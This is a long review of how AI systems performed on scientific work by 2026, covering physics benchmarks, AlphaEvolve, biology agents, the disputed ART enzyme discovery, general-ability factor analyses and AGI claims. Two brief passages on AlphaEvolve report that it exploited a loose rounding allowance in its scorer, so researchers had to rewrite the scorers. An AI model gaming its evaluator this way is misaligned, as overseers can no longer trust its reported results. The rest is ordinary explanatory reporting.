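Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for the hardest problems they could devise whose answers were unpublished, easy to verify and hard to guess. They received 50, in fields from fluid flow to black holes. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day. Many apply the method of a recent paper to a new case, for example by moving a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four.

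The team gave each agent software tools and no human hints, then ran the whole set once with web access and once without.

| Agent's model | Solved with web access | Solved without web access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

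Astra's 49 solutions are very strong evidence that one model can do skilled calculations across a whole discipline. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. Astra's full run cost only about $2.30 per problem. Most agents did about as well without web access, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the literature. A few solutions may have leaked, because some contributors used AI tools to work them out. Small differences between scores also mean little, because they come from a single run.

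Grading was harder than in formal mathematics. The team first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right. Training on the original answer key would have penalized the model for correct physics answers.

*TheoPhysEval* would not detect a missing argument if the final number was right. Models look weaker in *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which graded each part of their solutions against a rubric. The paper tested five models on deriving published results and on working out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. The best score was about 68% on the first kind of problem and, without outside materials, about 74% on the second. Tools helped four of the models complete more of the second kind, but conceptual errors and missing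 arguments remained.

Chandra and colleagues do not think their result makes the agents good physicists. Physicists also have to construct theories, ask interesting questions about them and turn those questions into calculations. In the team's experience, when a problem proves too hard, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting one, and the new problems they suggest often dwell on dull details. The team presents these as impressions that other researchers may not share, but it also reports that agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite their record in mathematics.

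### Why broad models overtook the specialists

The two olympiads are not a controlled comparison, because the problems differed and the amount of computing probably did too. DeepMind also continued to develop AlphaProof, so a specialist might have won gold in 2025 as well. Some of Gemini's success may have come from its extra mathematical training. Showing that breadth itself helps would require comparing a model trained only on mathematics with a broad one that had the same computing power.

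Even so, the evidence favours general models as the quicker route to new mathematics. They can read problems as people write them, without a translator, and methods that improve them in one subject can help in others. They can also use formal systems, the specialists' main advantage. GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof, much as Brown had suggested in 2025 that general AI could work with narrow formal systems, as human mathematicians do.

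This fits Bensinger's forecast that people would build general reasoners before narrow systems able to do a whole science. But the results don't show that proving theorems *requires* breadth outside mathematics. The systems also didn't fully automate mathematics, since people chose the problems in all three 2026 cases.

### What a checker makes possible

With a reliable checker, most attempts at a problem can fail without harm, as long as one succeeds and the checker can confirm it. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had worked for the full 88 hours, their combined working time would have been about 100 years. A laboratory that tested 10,000 ideas, by contrast, would need materials and equipment for each one.

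Language models do not depend entirely on automatic checking. In 2025, they wrote olympiad proofs that only people could mark, and OpenAI's team said that its progress on such tasks had encouraged it to attempt the olympiad. This is the best reason to expect some of the ability to carry over to other sciences. But an olympiad proof is still fairly easy to judge, because an expert can do it in a few hours from the text alone.

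Experiments are a harder obstacle to overcome. Wei expected the International Physics Olympiad to be harder for AI than the mathematical one because it includes practical work, and his colleague Sheryl Hsu said they would need to solve robotics first. Brown pointed out that long tasks slow development even in mathematics. If a model works on a problem for a month, its developers need a month to find out whether a new version does better. Slow experiments, like the halicin team's tuberculosis cultures, would cause the same kind of delay.

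## AlphaEvolve and biology agents: general models joined to narrow tools

The mathematical results of 2026 came from broad language models that could check their work with Lean, a narrow tool. Researchers have combined general models with narrow tools in other fields too. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs and a separate program scores them. In biology, language models run specialist software that predicts and designs proteins, and people test the results in a laboratory. We can ask what each part of these systems contributes and what would go wrong without it.

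### FunSearch and the cycle behind AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023. People give FunSearch a program that attempts some problem and a scoring function that runs the program and returns a number. A language model proposes changes to the program, the scoring function rates each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

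One of FunSearch's test problems was online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Suppose each bin holds 10 units, and items of size 5, 7, 3 and 5 arrive in that order. One cycle might go like this:

1. People write a starting program that puts each item in the first bin with enough room. The 5 goes into bin 1, the 7 into bin 2 and the 3 into bin 1. Neither bin has room for the last 5, so the program needs three bins.
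2. The system puts this program and its score into a prompt and asks the language model for a better version.
3. The model changes the rule, so that each item goes into the fullest bin with enough room.
4. The scorer runs the new version. The 3 now fills bin 2, the last 5 fills bin 1, and two bins are enough.
5. The system stores the new version with its score. It builds the next prompt from the best programs so far, along with some different ones for variety.

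A real scorer would use far more items. The rule in step 3 is an old one called "best fit". FunSearch went on to find better rules, which use the fullest bin only when the item fits very tightly. Otherwise, they choose a bin that will have more space left over, because later items rarely fill a small gap.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, when the largest known had 496. It also improved the lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow as dimensions are added. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes this as the largest improvement to the bound in 20 years.

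AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same cycle with much stronger language models. FunSearch changed a single short function and often needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines and usually needs only thousands of proposals, so it can spend hours scoring each one.

### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. DeBardeleben notes that AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement on Strassen's for 4×4 complex matrices in 56 years. Other researchers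 soon found a 48-multiplication method that does not need complex numbers.

The saving grows with larger matrices, because each entry can be a block that the method multiplies in the same way. Matrices with 4,096 rows (4⁶) have six levels of blocks, so the method needs 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, about 12% fewer. The calculation may not run 12% faster, though, because additions and moving data also take time.

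People gave AlphaEvolve a standard numerical search program, which it improved until the program found the 48-multiplication method. This broader approach also did well against AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero that DeepMind had built only to find ways of multiplying matrices. In 2022, AlphaTensor reached 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, but only in a restricted arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve improved the best known methods for 14 sizes of matrix.

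Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in geometry, number theory and other areas of mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. For example, it showed that in 11 dimensions at least 593 spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. These percentages are weak evidence about mathematics as a whole, because people picked problems whose answers a program could score.

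In November 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues reported tests of AlphaEvolve on a larger set of 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved several. It was also good at exploiting flaws in the scoring, such as a loose allowance for rounding errors, so the team had to write its scorers carefully. Google's data centres use a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve that recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average.

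Progress on problems of this type has since been fast. Mathematicians keep a table of the largest known networks in which each node has a limited number of links and any two nodes are within a given number of steps of each other. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records in roughly the first nine months of 2026, across 80 of the table's 126 entries. The rise in new records coincided with the spread of AI-assisted search, although DeBardeleben cautions that we cannot tell from the data whether AI caused it.

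The language model gives AlphaEvolve its breadth. It can use several programming languages and a great many mathematical techniques, so the same system can work on spheres and on data centres. Without it, the system could change programs at random, but most of those changes would stop a program from running. Older evolutionary methods avoided this with rules for making sensible changes, but people often had to design these rules for each type of problem. The model's quality also matters, since AlphaEvolve did worse on both matrix multiplication and the sphere problem when Google DeepMind used only a small language model.

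The scorer provides the precision, and each scorer is narrow because it measures answers to a single problem. Without a scorer, the model would still suggest plausible programs, but the system could not tell which were better. Google DeepMind also tested a version that kept the scorer but gave the model the same starting program every time. That version also did worse, so the system needs to build on its earlier successes.

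### The Virtual Lab's nanobodies

Few answers in biology can be scored both quickly and reliably. Software can predict whether a new protein will bind to a virus, but confirming the prediction takes an experiment. The Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues described in 2025, used language models to plan the work leading up to that experiment. Biohub's *AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly* reports that Kyle Swanson, a doctoral student in James Zou's group, led the study.

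The aim was to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. All the agents ran on the same language model, GPT-4o, with prompts that gave them different roles. A "principal investigator" agent led a team with an immunologist, a machine-learning specialist and a computational biologist, and another agent criticised their proposals. A human researcher supplied the agenda for the agents' meetings.

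| Work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Set the goal and write the agendas | People |
| Decide to modify four existing nanobodies instead of designing new ones from nothing | Language-model agents |
| Choose the specialist tools and write code to connect them | Language-model agents |
| Judge which mutations look plausible in a protein sequence | ESM, a model trained on protein sequences |
| Predict how the nanobody and the viral protein fit together | AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold for groups of proteins |
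| Estimate how strongly they bind | Rosetta, a program that calculates the energy of protein structures |
| Decide how to combine the three scores | Language-model agents |
| Make and test 92 designs | People |

More than 90% of the designs could be produced in soluble form. Two bound better to the recent variants JN.1 or KP.3 and still bound to the original virus. John Pak, a biologist who worked on the study, told Biohub that the agents were very fast and that their plan was "quite creative" but reasonable.

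Two of the 92 designs were useful, which is a modest yield but a real laboratory result. The study did not compare the agents with a human team using the same tools, so we cannot tell whether the agents planned better or worse than specialists would have.

GPT-4o had no reliable way to judge how a mutation would affect binding, so without the specialist models the agents would have had to guess which designs to make. The specialist models could not have decided to start from existing nanobodies or combined their own scores. People could have done that planning instead, as they did in the search for halicin. The Virtual Lab is therefore good evidence that a language model can take over some of the planning around narrow tools, but much weaker evidence that the planning requires a language model.

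### What happens without the tools

A case study described by Anthropic shows more directly how much a general model gains from narrow software. Researchers asked several agents, including Claude and GPT, to fetch sequences from a virus database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. When the researchers added gget virus, a program that retrieves records by fixed rules, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The models could understand the request, but they made mistakes in carrying out the repetitive task.

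Biomni, an agent for many kinds of biology, can choose from a large set of tools and databases. According to *A Research Agent for All Biology*, experts rated its instructions for cloning DNA at about 4.5 out of 5 across ten tests. Instructions by human experts scored about the same, and those from the language model Claude 4 Sonnet alone scored much lower.

By August 2026, a language model could run a much larger design project. Anthropic asked Claude to design binders, which are small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing open-source design and folding models, and screened the candidates. Claude could use up to 12,500 hours of processor time in a 48-hour session. Adaptyv Bio, which tested the designs, concluded that Claude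 was "at least expert-level" at coordinating protein-design tools.

People still supplied some of the expertise. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* notes that Claude's instructions ran to about 16,000 words. Without a test that uses a much shorter prompt, it is hard to say how much of the planning came from the model and how much from the people who wrote those instructions.

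The division between general planner and narrow tool can also shift. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* also describes a task in which Claude worked out a chemical sample's purity from a laboratory's raw instrument files and a two-sentence prompt. Claude got 96.4%, and the laboratory's own figure was 96.33%. In tasks like this, a general model can do analysis that used to need a specialist with specialist software, although the measurements still come from an instrument.

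### The search for a CRISPR-like enzyme system

In the binder project, people chose the targets and Claude had to design binders for them. Anthropic's next biology project, announced in September 2026, gave its agents a more open task. They had to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against viruses.

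In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues used a general language model because they wanted to know whether it could notice oddities that standard database-search software overlooks. That software sorts proteins by features that people have listed in advance, so it misses anything odd that is not on the list. Human experts can notice such oddities, but there is far too much data for them to read.

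In the search that Constantin (2026) describes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, one agent planned and carried out each task and a second reviewed the work. Agents could also open new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

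An agent made the find during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that became the basis of modern gene editing. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR as strange repeats in DNA.

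Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats. Anthropic's scientists found evidence that the repeats produce a set of separate short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the viral RNA 15 minutes after infection. Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active or what the system does for the virus.

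The agents used about 216 million tokens, roughly one token for every nine clusters in the database, so Claude can have read only a tiny part of it. Conventional search programs must have done most of the sifting, and the agents would never have reached the right stretch of DNA without them. However, a standard pipeline with no language model would probably have passed over the repeats. A programmer could easily have added a repeat counter, but only after someone thought that repeats might matter.

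Even the detection may have been partly specialised. Yoon and colleagues traced it to particular signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This fits Goldfeder and colleagues' suggestion that a broad system needs specialised parts to do a specialist's job well. Here, the parts developed during training, and nobody had to design them for the search.

### The dispute over the discovery

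Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team already knew about the system. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and the team had nicknamed them "jumbotrons" after the unusually large viruses that carry them. The team had not published its findings. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) adds that the team had been sharing its research with Claude.

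Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Bot Mutiny found no evidence that settled the matter.

Priority matters a great deal to the Copenhagen team, but how Claude noticed the repeats is more relevant to what the model can do. Its remark about seeing them "by eye" would be much less impressive if it had learned about them from the team's conversations or if people had steered it towards them. Anthropic's statements differ somewhat on how much people guided it. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude had "only high-level direction" from scientists, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the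 system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report, as Bot Mutiny describes it, divides the work into a search without human intervention and a later phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote the code.

If Anthropic's account of the first phase is right, Claude independently noticed in a day something that experts considered worth years of study. That would be a real achievement for a general model, even if the Copenhagen team noticed it first.

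Other biologists doubted that it was a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, mentions a widely shared post by one biologist who said that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often easier than working out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports this, since biologists took about 25 years to get from the first sighting of its repeats to a tool for editing genes. But the first sighting was still necessary, and a fixed pipeline would probably have missed it.

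### When the variables or the goal are wrong

Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, make a broader objection to AI systems for science. Most of these systems start from a research structure that people have already chosen, and search inside it. They may search extremely well and still be unable to tell that the structure is wrong. Yang and colleagues write a task of this kind as

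*Q* = (*P*, *R*, *G*, *T*, *V*)

where *P* is the problem, *R* the way of representing it, *G* the goal, *T* the available tools and *V* the evaluator, which decides whether an answer is good enough.

Suppose an AI system adjusts the temperature of a chemical reaction to raise the yield, which really depends on humidity, and nobody records humidity. The system will recommend whichever temperature it happened to try on dry days. Testing more temperatures won't reveal the mistake, because humidity is not among the variables. Someone has to notice that the same temperature gives different results on different days, suspect a missing cause and decide to measure it.

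The objection applies to the three systems to different degrees.

| Part of the task | AlphaEvolve | Virtual Lab | Enzyme search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | People chose it | People chose it | People set a broad brief, and agents opened new tasks within it |
| Representation | People supplied a program, which the model could rewrite | Agents chose to work with mutations of known nanobodies | Agents could read the raw DNA and notice features that nobody had listed |
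| Goal | People defined a score | People set the aim, and agents turned it into a combined score | People asked for new enzyme systems |
| Tools | People supplied them | Agents chose existing tools | Agents wrote and ran their own analyses |
| Evaluator | A scoring program | Specialist models, then laboratory tests | A reviewing agent, then people and laboratory tests |

AlphaEvolve is the clearest case of a system that could not detect a flaw in its own scorer. Its score went up when it exploited a loose allowance for rounding errors, so Tao and his colleagues had to notice the problem and rewrite the scorer. Similarly, a score that counts only multiplications gives a search no information about running time, even if that is what the user cares about. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about FunSearch and AlphaTensor in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with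 Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, attributing their success to bounded search spaces and reliable objectives.

Laboratory tests gave the Virtual Lab an outside check on whether the agents' combined score was a good guide to binding. If the score had proved a poor guide, the agents would have needed to work out whether the fault was in the score, the predicted structures or the experiment. Yang and colleagues consider this ability to trace a failure to its source essential to discovery, but the Virtual Lab's single round of published designs gave the agents little chance to show it.

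The enzyme search is the best counterexample of the three. Nobody had told the agents to look for repeats, but one of them added that feature to the investigation. Bensinger's argument is about deciding which aspects of the world matter to a question, and the agent did this on a small scale. The scale was small because the agents kept to the brief and did not have to abandon a theory that had stopped working.

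Almost by definition, a fixed search cannot find a variable that it has no way to represent. Yang and colleagues do not settle whether a general model, free to change the task, would notice the missing variable. They cite evaluations in which agents completed long research workflows but did not reliably revise their ideas when the evidence contradicted them. Their example of a better system, GALILEO, designs small proteins as possible drugs, makes them with robots and tests them. Over five rounds, the results changed which biological targets it pursued, which tests it used and how it explained the effects. But people did some of the laboratory work, and Yang and colleagues count human participants as part of the system, so GALILEO could meet their standard even if people did most of the rethinking.

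More computing power alone may not solve the problem. DeBardeleben describes a study by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system built a network of scientific ideas over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it kept adding concepts but got no further from where it had started. DeBardeleben also warns that many proposals can look plausible while all resting on the same mistaken assumption. Using several different models may help, but less if they share training data. He therefore suggests that laboratories reserve some capacity for experiments that could prove the whole programme wrong.

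## How general language models are, by the tests

By 2026, the leading language models could prove theorems, run protein-design software and notice repeats in viral DNA. This range might come from one broad ability or from many skills that developers trained separately. A model with one broad ability should adapt fairly easily to an unfamiliar science, while a model with separate skills would need new data and practice for each new science. Researchers have looked for evidence of either explanation in tables of test scores.

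### How to extract a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained the pattern. Researchers now look for a similar factor in AI models, using their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the method, which four invented models can illustrate.

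| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Biology | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 40 | −1.1 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 20 | −1.6 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 | +1.1 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 | +1.6 |

1. Put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average (here always 50) and dividing by its standard deviation (here about 25.8).
2. Measure how closely the benchmarks agree. Mathematics and coding have a correlation of 0.6, and biology has a correlation of 0.8 with each of them.
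3. Find the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most between models, using weights whose squares add up to 1. Here it is *G* = 0.56 × mathematics + 0.56 × coding + 0.61 × biology, which gives the general scores in the table.
4. Compare its variance with the total. Each rescaled benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total is 3. *G* has a variance of 2.47, or 82% of the total. With three unrelated benchmarks, the share would be only a third.

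Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If all its weights are positive and it accounts for most of the variation, researchers describe it as a general factor. A single score still loses some information. For example, model D has the highest general score, but model C is better at coding.

### What the analyses found

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used principal components to map the abilities of language models and found that the map predicted a model's performance, including as an agent (recounted in Zhu, *One Capability or Many?*, 2026). Epoch AI later combined 39 benchmarks into a single index. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), rates both the difficulty of benchmarks and the ability of models, much as chess websites rate both puzzles and players. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a model's score on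 this index predicts its actual benchmark scores very well.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also found one dominant factor.

| Analysis | Data | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 versions of models, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
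| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | A dataset called WILD | Almost 70% |
| Epoch AI | The data behind its index, limited to benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but most are higher than the 40–60% that Krakauer gives as typical for human intelligence tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models in exactly the same order. The correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks on different subjects as between benchmarks on the same subject.

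Studies agree less about what remains after the first factor. Epoch AI found a second component that was only just distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it tended to do better on agent tasks and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. In Zhu's analysis, standard tests supported only one factor, but three factors predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis slightly better than a simple average did. For four benchmarks of paid work and tool use, the three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for the average. The advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

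### Why one factor does not prove one ability

Suppose that models A and B in the invented example came out in 2023 and models C and D in 2026. The earlier pair averages 30 on every benchmark and the later pair 70. Within each pair, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, and biology has no consistent relation to either. The general factor came entirely from the later pair's higher average scores on every benchmark.

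Real data are less extreme, but in Zhu's analysis release dates still accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for them reduced the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no reduction. Krakauer compared models released close together and found that the factor's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Models may be becoming more specialised, but the 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from only four.

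An adjustment for dates also removes real progress. Epoch AI describes two reasons newer models may do better at everything. In the "deep" explanation, developers can only raise one underlying ability, and all the scores rise with it. In the "contingent" explanation, each ability needs separate work, but developers improve all of them at once because customers want them all and developers can afford to provide them. The table of scores would look almost the same in either case.

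Epoch AI took the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and agent tasks, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude later proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the weakness did not last, but the proof doesn't show why. Anthropic may have trained its models harder on mathematics, or their mathematics may have improved with their general ability.

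A controlled experiment would be much more informative about transfer than leaderboards, where successive models differ in their data, algorithms and later training all at once. Researchers could train a copy of a model further on mathematics alone, then compare it with the original on unrelated work such as legal analysis and planning an experiment. If the copy did better at both, the extra training would have developed a broader ability. A second copy, given the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, would show whether the mathematics itself was responsible.

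If the contingent explanation is mostly right, models can still become very general, but each new science will require separate effort, probably the most where experiments are slow.

### The ability profile in *A Definition of AGI*

Factor analysis works from differences between models, so it cannot detect an ability that every model has or that every model lacks. It can therefore be true both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are very uneven, although the ADeLe Team, who developed a different way of evaluating AI, consider these claims inconsistent. If every model were excellent at algebra and hopeless at remembering last week's work, for example, a single factor could still explain all the differences between them.

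One way around the problem is to choose the abilities in advance. The ADeLe Team use 18 abilities, rate how much of each a task requires, and then predict whether a model will succeed. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means the model matches a well-educated adult.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
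|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's lowest score, zero, was for storing new long-term memories. Some of its other low scores had a common cause, which was difficulty with images and sound. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain that models had a good working memory for text but a poor one for images and sound. Leading models also did much better on visual reasoning puzzles when they received a written description instead of the picture, so their difficulty was probably more with seeing the puzzles than with reasoning about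 them. GPT-5 lost marks on memory retrieval because it gave false answers to more than 30% of questions in a test of obscure facts.

A high total can hide the complete absence of one ability. A system with full marks on nine abilities and no way to learn anything lasting would score 90%. Khoja and Hiscott acknowledge this problem, suggesting that the whole system may be only as strong as its weakest part. Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

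In August 2026, the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so the 57% score is out of date for the best systems. The profile is more useful as a list of things to check.

### The gaps that people named in 2023

The LessWrong discussion of Altman's interview in 2023 listed three things language models lacked: memory beyond a single conversation, the ability to work on very long problems, and learning after training. Developers have made much more progress on the first two than on the third.

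Memory has improved mainly through software around the model. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places an AI system in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward notes it chose to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with software from OpenAI, according to Constantin's (2026) *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. This software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed earlier exploration so Astra could keep using it.

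*AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, suggests that the lower score is closer to a measure of the model alone, while the higher one measures a complete system optimised for the purpose. Both results are legitimate, but the higher one matters more for containment, since people will use these models with whatever software makes them most capable. The 37-point difference shows how much a model's apparent generality can depend on its memory.

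This memory may not last beyond the task. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that Astra invented its own notation for unfamiliar environments but did not carry it over to new tasks. A scientist would normally keep a useful notation for the next problem.

Models can also work on far longer problems than they could in 2023. OpenAI's agents spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, but this is little evidence of how often such efforts succeed. According to Huxiu, Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only about 70 minutes at 80%.

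If Astra's risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, as in LeCun's error formula, a 50% success rate at 12 hours would imply an 80% rate at about 3.9 hours. Astra actually reaches 80% only on tasks less than a third that long. It must therefore fail at a fair number of short tasks while completing some very long ones, so a task's length alone is a poor guide to whether Astra can do it.

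Learning after training remains the largest gap. Khoja and Hiscott described the models of 2025 as "frozen", because using them did not change their parameters. A model could put new information in its context (the text it has available while answering), but this became impractical over weeks or months. Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering could probably fill the other gaps, but lasting learning would need a breakthrough, perhaps about as large as the one that produced reasoning models. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show impressive learning within a task, but the consultancy Forrester notes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that this learning "dies with the run".

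The LessWrong commenter who thought only engineering remained was therefore largely right about long problems and partly right about memory. The remaining gap in memory is a handicap for science, because an agent can read its notes from an earlier experiment but does not get better at experimenting with practice unless its developers train it again.

### General models and scientific specialists

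If language models had one broad ability, we might expect the strongest general models to beat specialised ones in science too, but the evidence on this appears to conflict. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. The 24 general models answered 37.3% correctly on average, and the four specialised in science answered 25.0%. But in *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey of 28 scientific disciplines, Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026) found that small specialised models often outperformed much larger general ones.

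The two papers use "specialised" for different kinds of system. Many of the survey's examples have one main job. RetroDFM-R, for instance, works out how to make a molecule from simpler ones, and its training used rewards based on checkable chemistry. The specialists that Han and colleagues evaluated were meant for science as a whole, which makes them fairly general by ordinary standards. They were tested on questions from 17 sub-fields, and 514 of the questions spanned more than one of the three main disciplines.

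*Science Edge Evaluation* also tests a different kind of work, drawing conclusions from experimental evidence such as spectra, microscope images and tables. A model may need to read a value from a graph, apply knowledge of how the instrument works and determine what the result supports, so training on scientific facts helps with only part of the task.

Ferdinan and colleagues give three reasons why small specialist models succeed. The models don't use capacity on casual conversation or unrelated web text, they can train on reliable answers from a single field, and the field's rules limit the possibilities they have to consider. The second reason is probably the most important, since it also explains much of the success of AlphaFold and the mathematical provers. The first is a less convincing explanation of why a small model beats a much larger one, which may have plenty of capacity to spare.

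Neither result isolates the effect of specialisation. Han and colleagues say that their comparison does not separate specialisation from differences in size, training and settings. Their general group included the strongest models of 2026, and all four specialists came from the Intern family. The survey may have the opposite bias, towards specialised models, because researchers who introduce one usually choose the task on which to test it.

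Together, the results suggest that a specialist does well when people have fixed the task and can check the answers, but a strong general model does better when a question combines several kinds of evidence. Even on such questions, the general models were unreliable. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, got 54.9% right, or 56.1% when it could search the web. The most common errors came from reading images imprecisely, followed by relying on familiar knowledge when the evidence supported a different answer.

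Han and colleagues also asked the same questions with the images removed. Accuracy fell for every model, by 14.5 percentage points on average, but the models said that evidence was missing and declined to give a definite answer in only 9.2% of cases. The instructions asked for an answer, so this figure probably exaggerates the problem. Still, a scientist has to recognise when the data cannot settle a question, and broad knowledge does not seem to guarantee that ability.

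### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that executives thought the release could mark the moment when AI equalled human capabilities. Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Huxiu reports that when Brockman was asked whether he was formally announcing AGI, he said the term had become more of a spiritual concept for the company.

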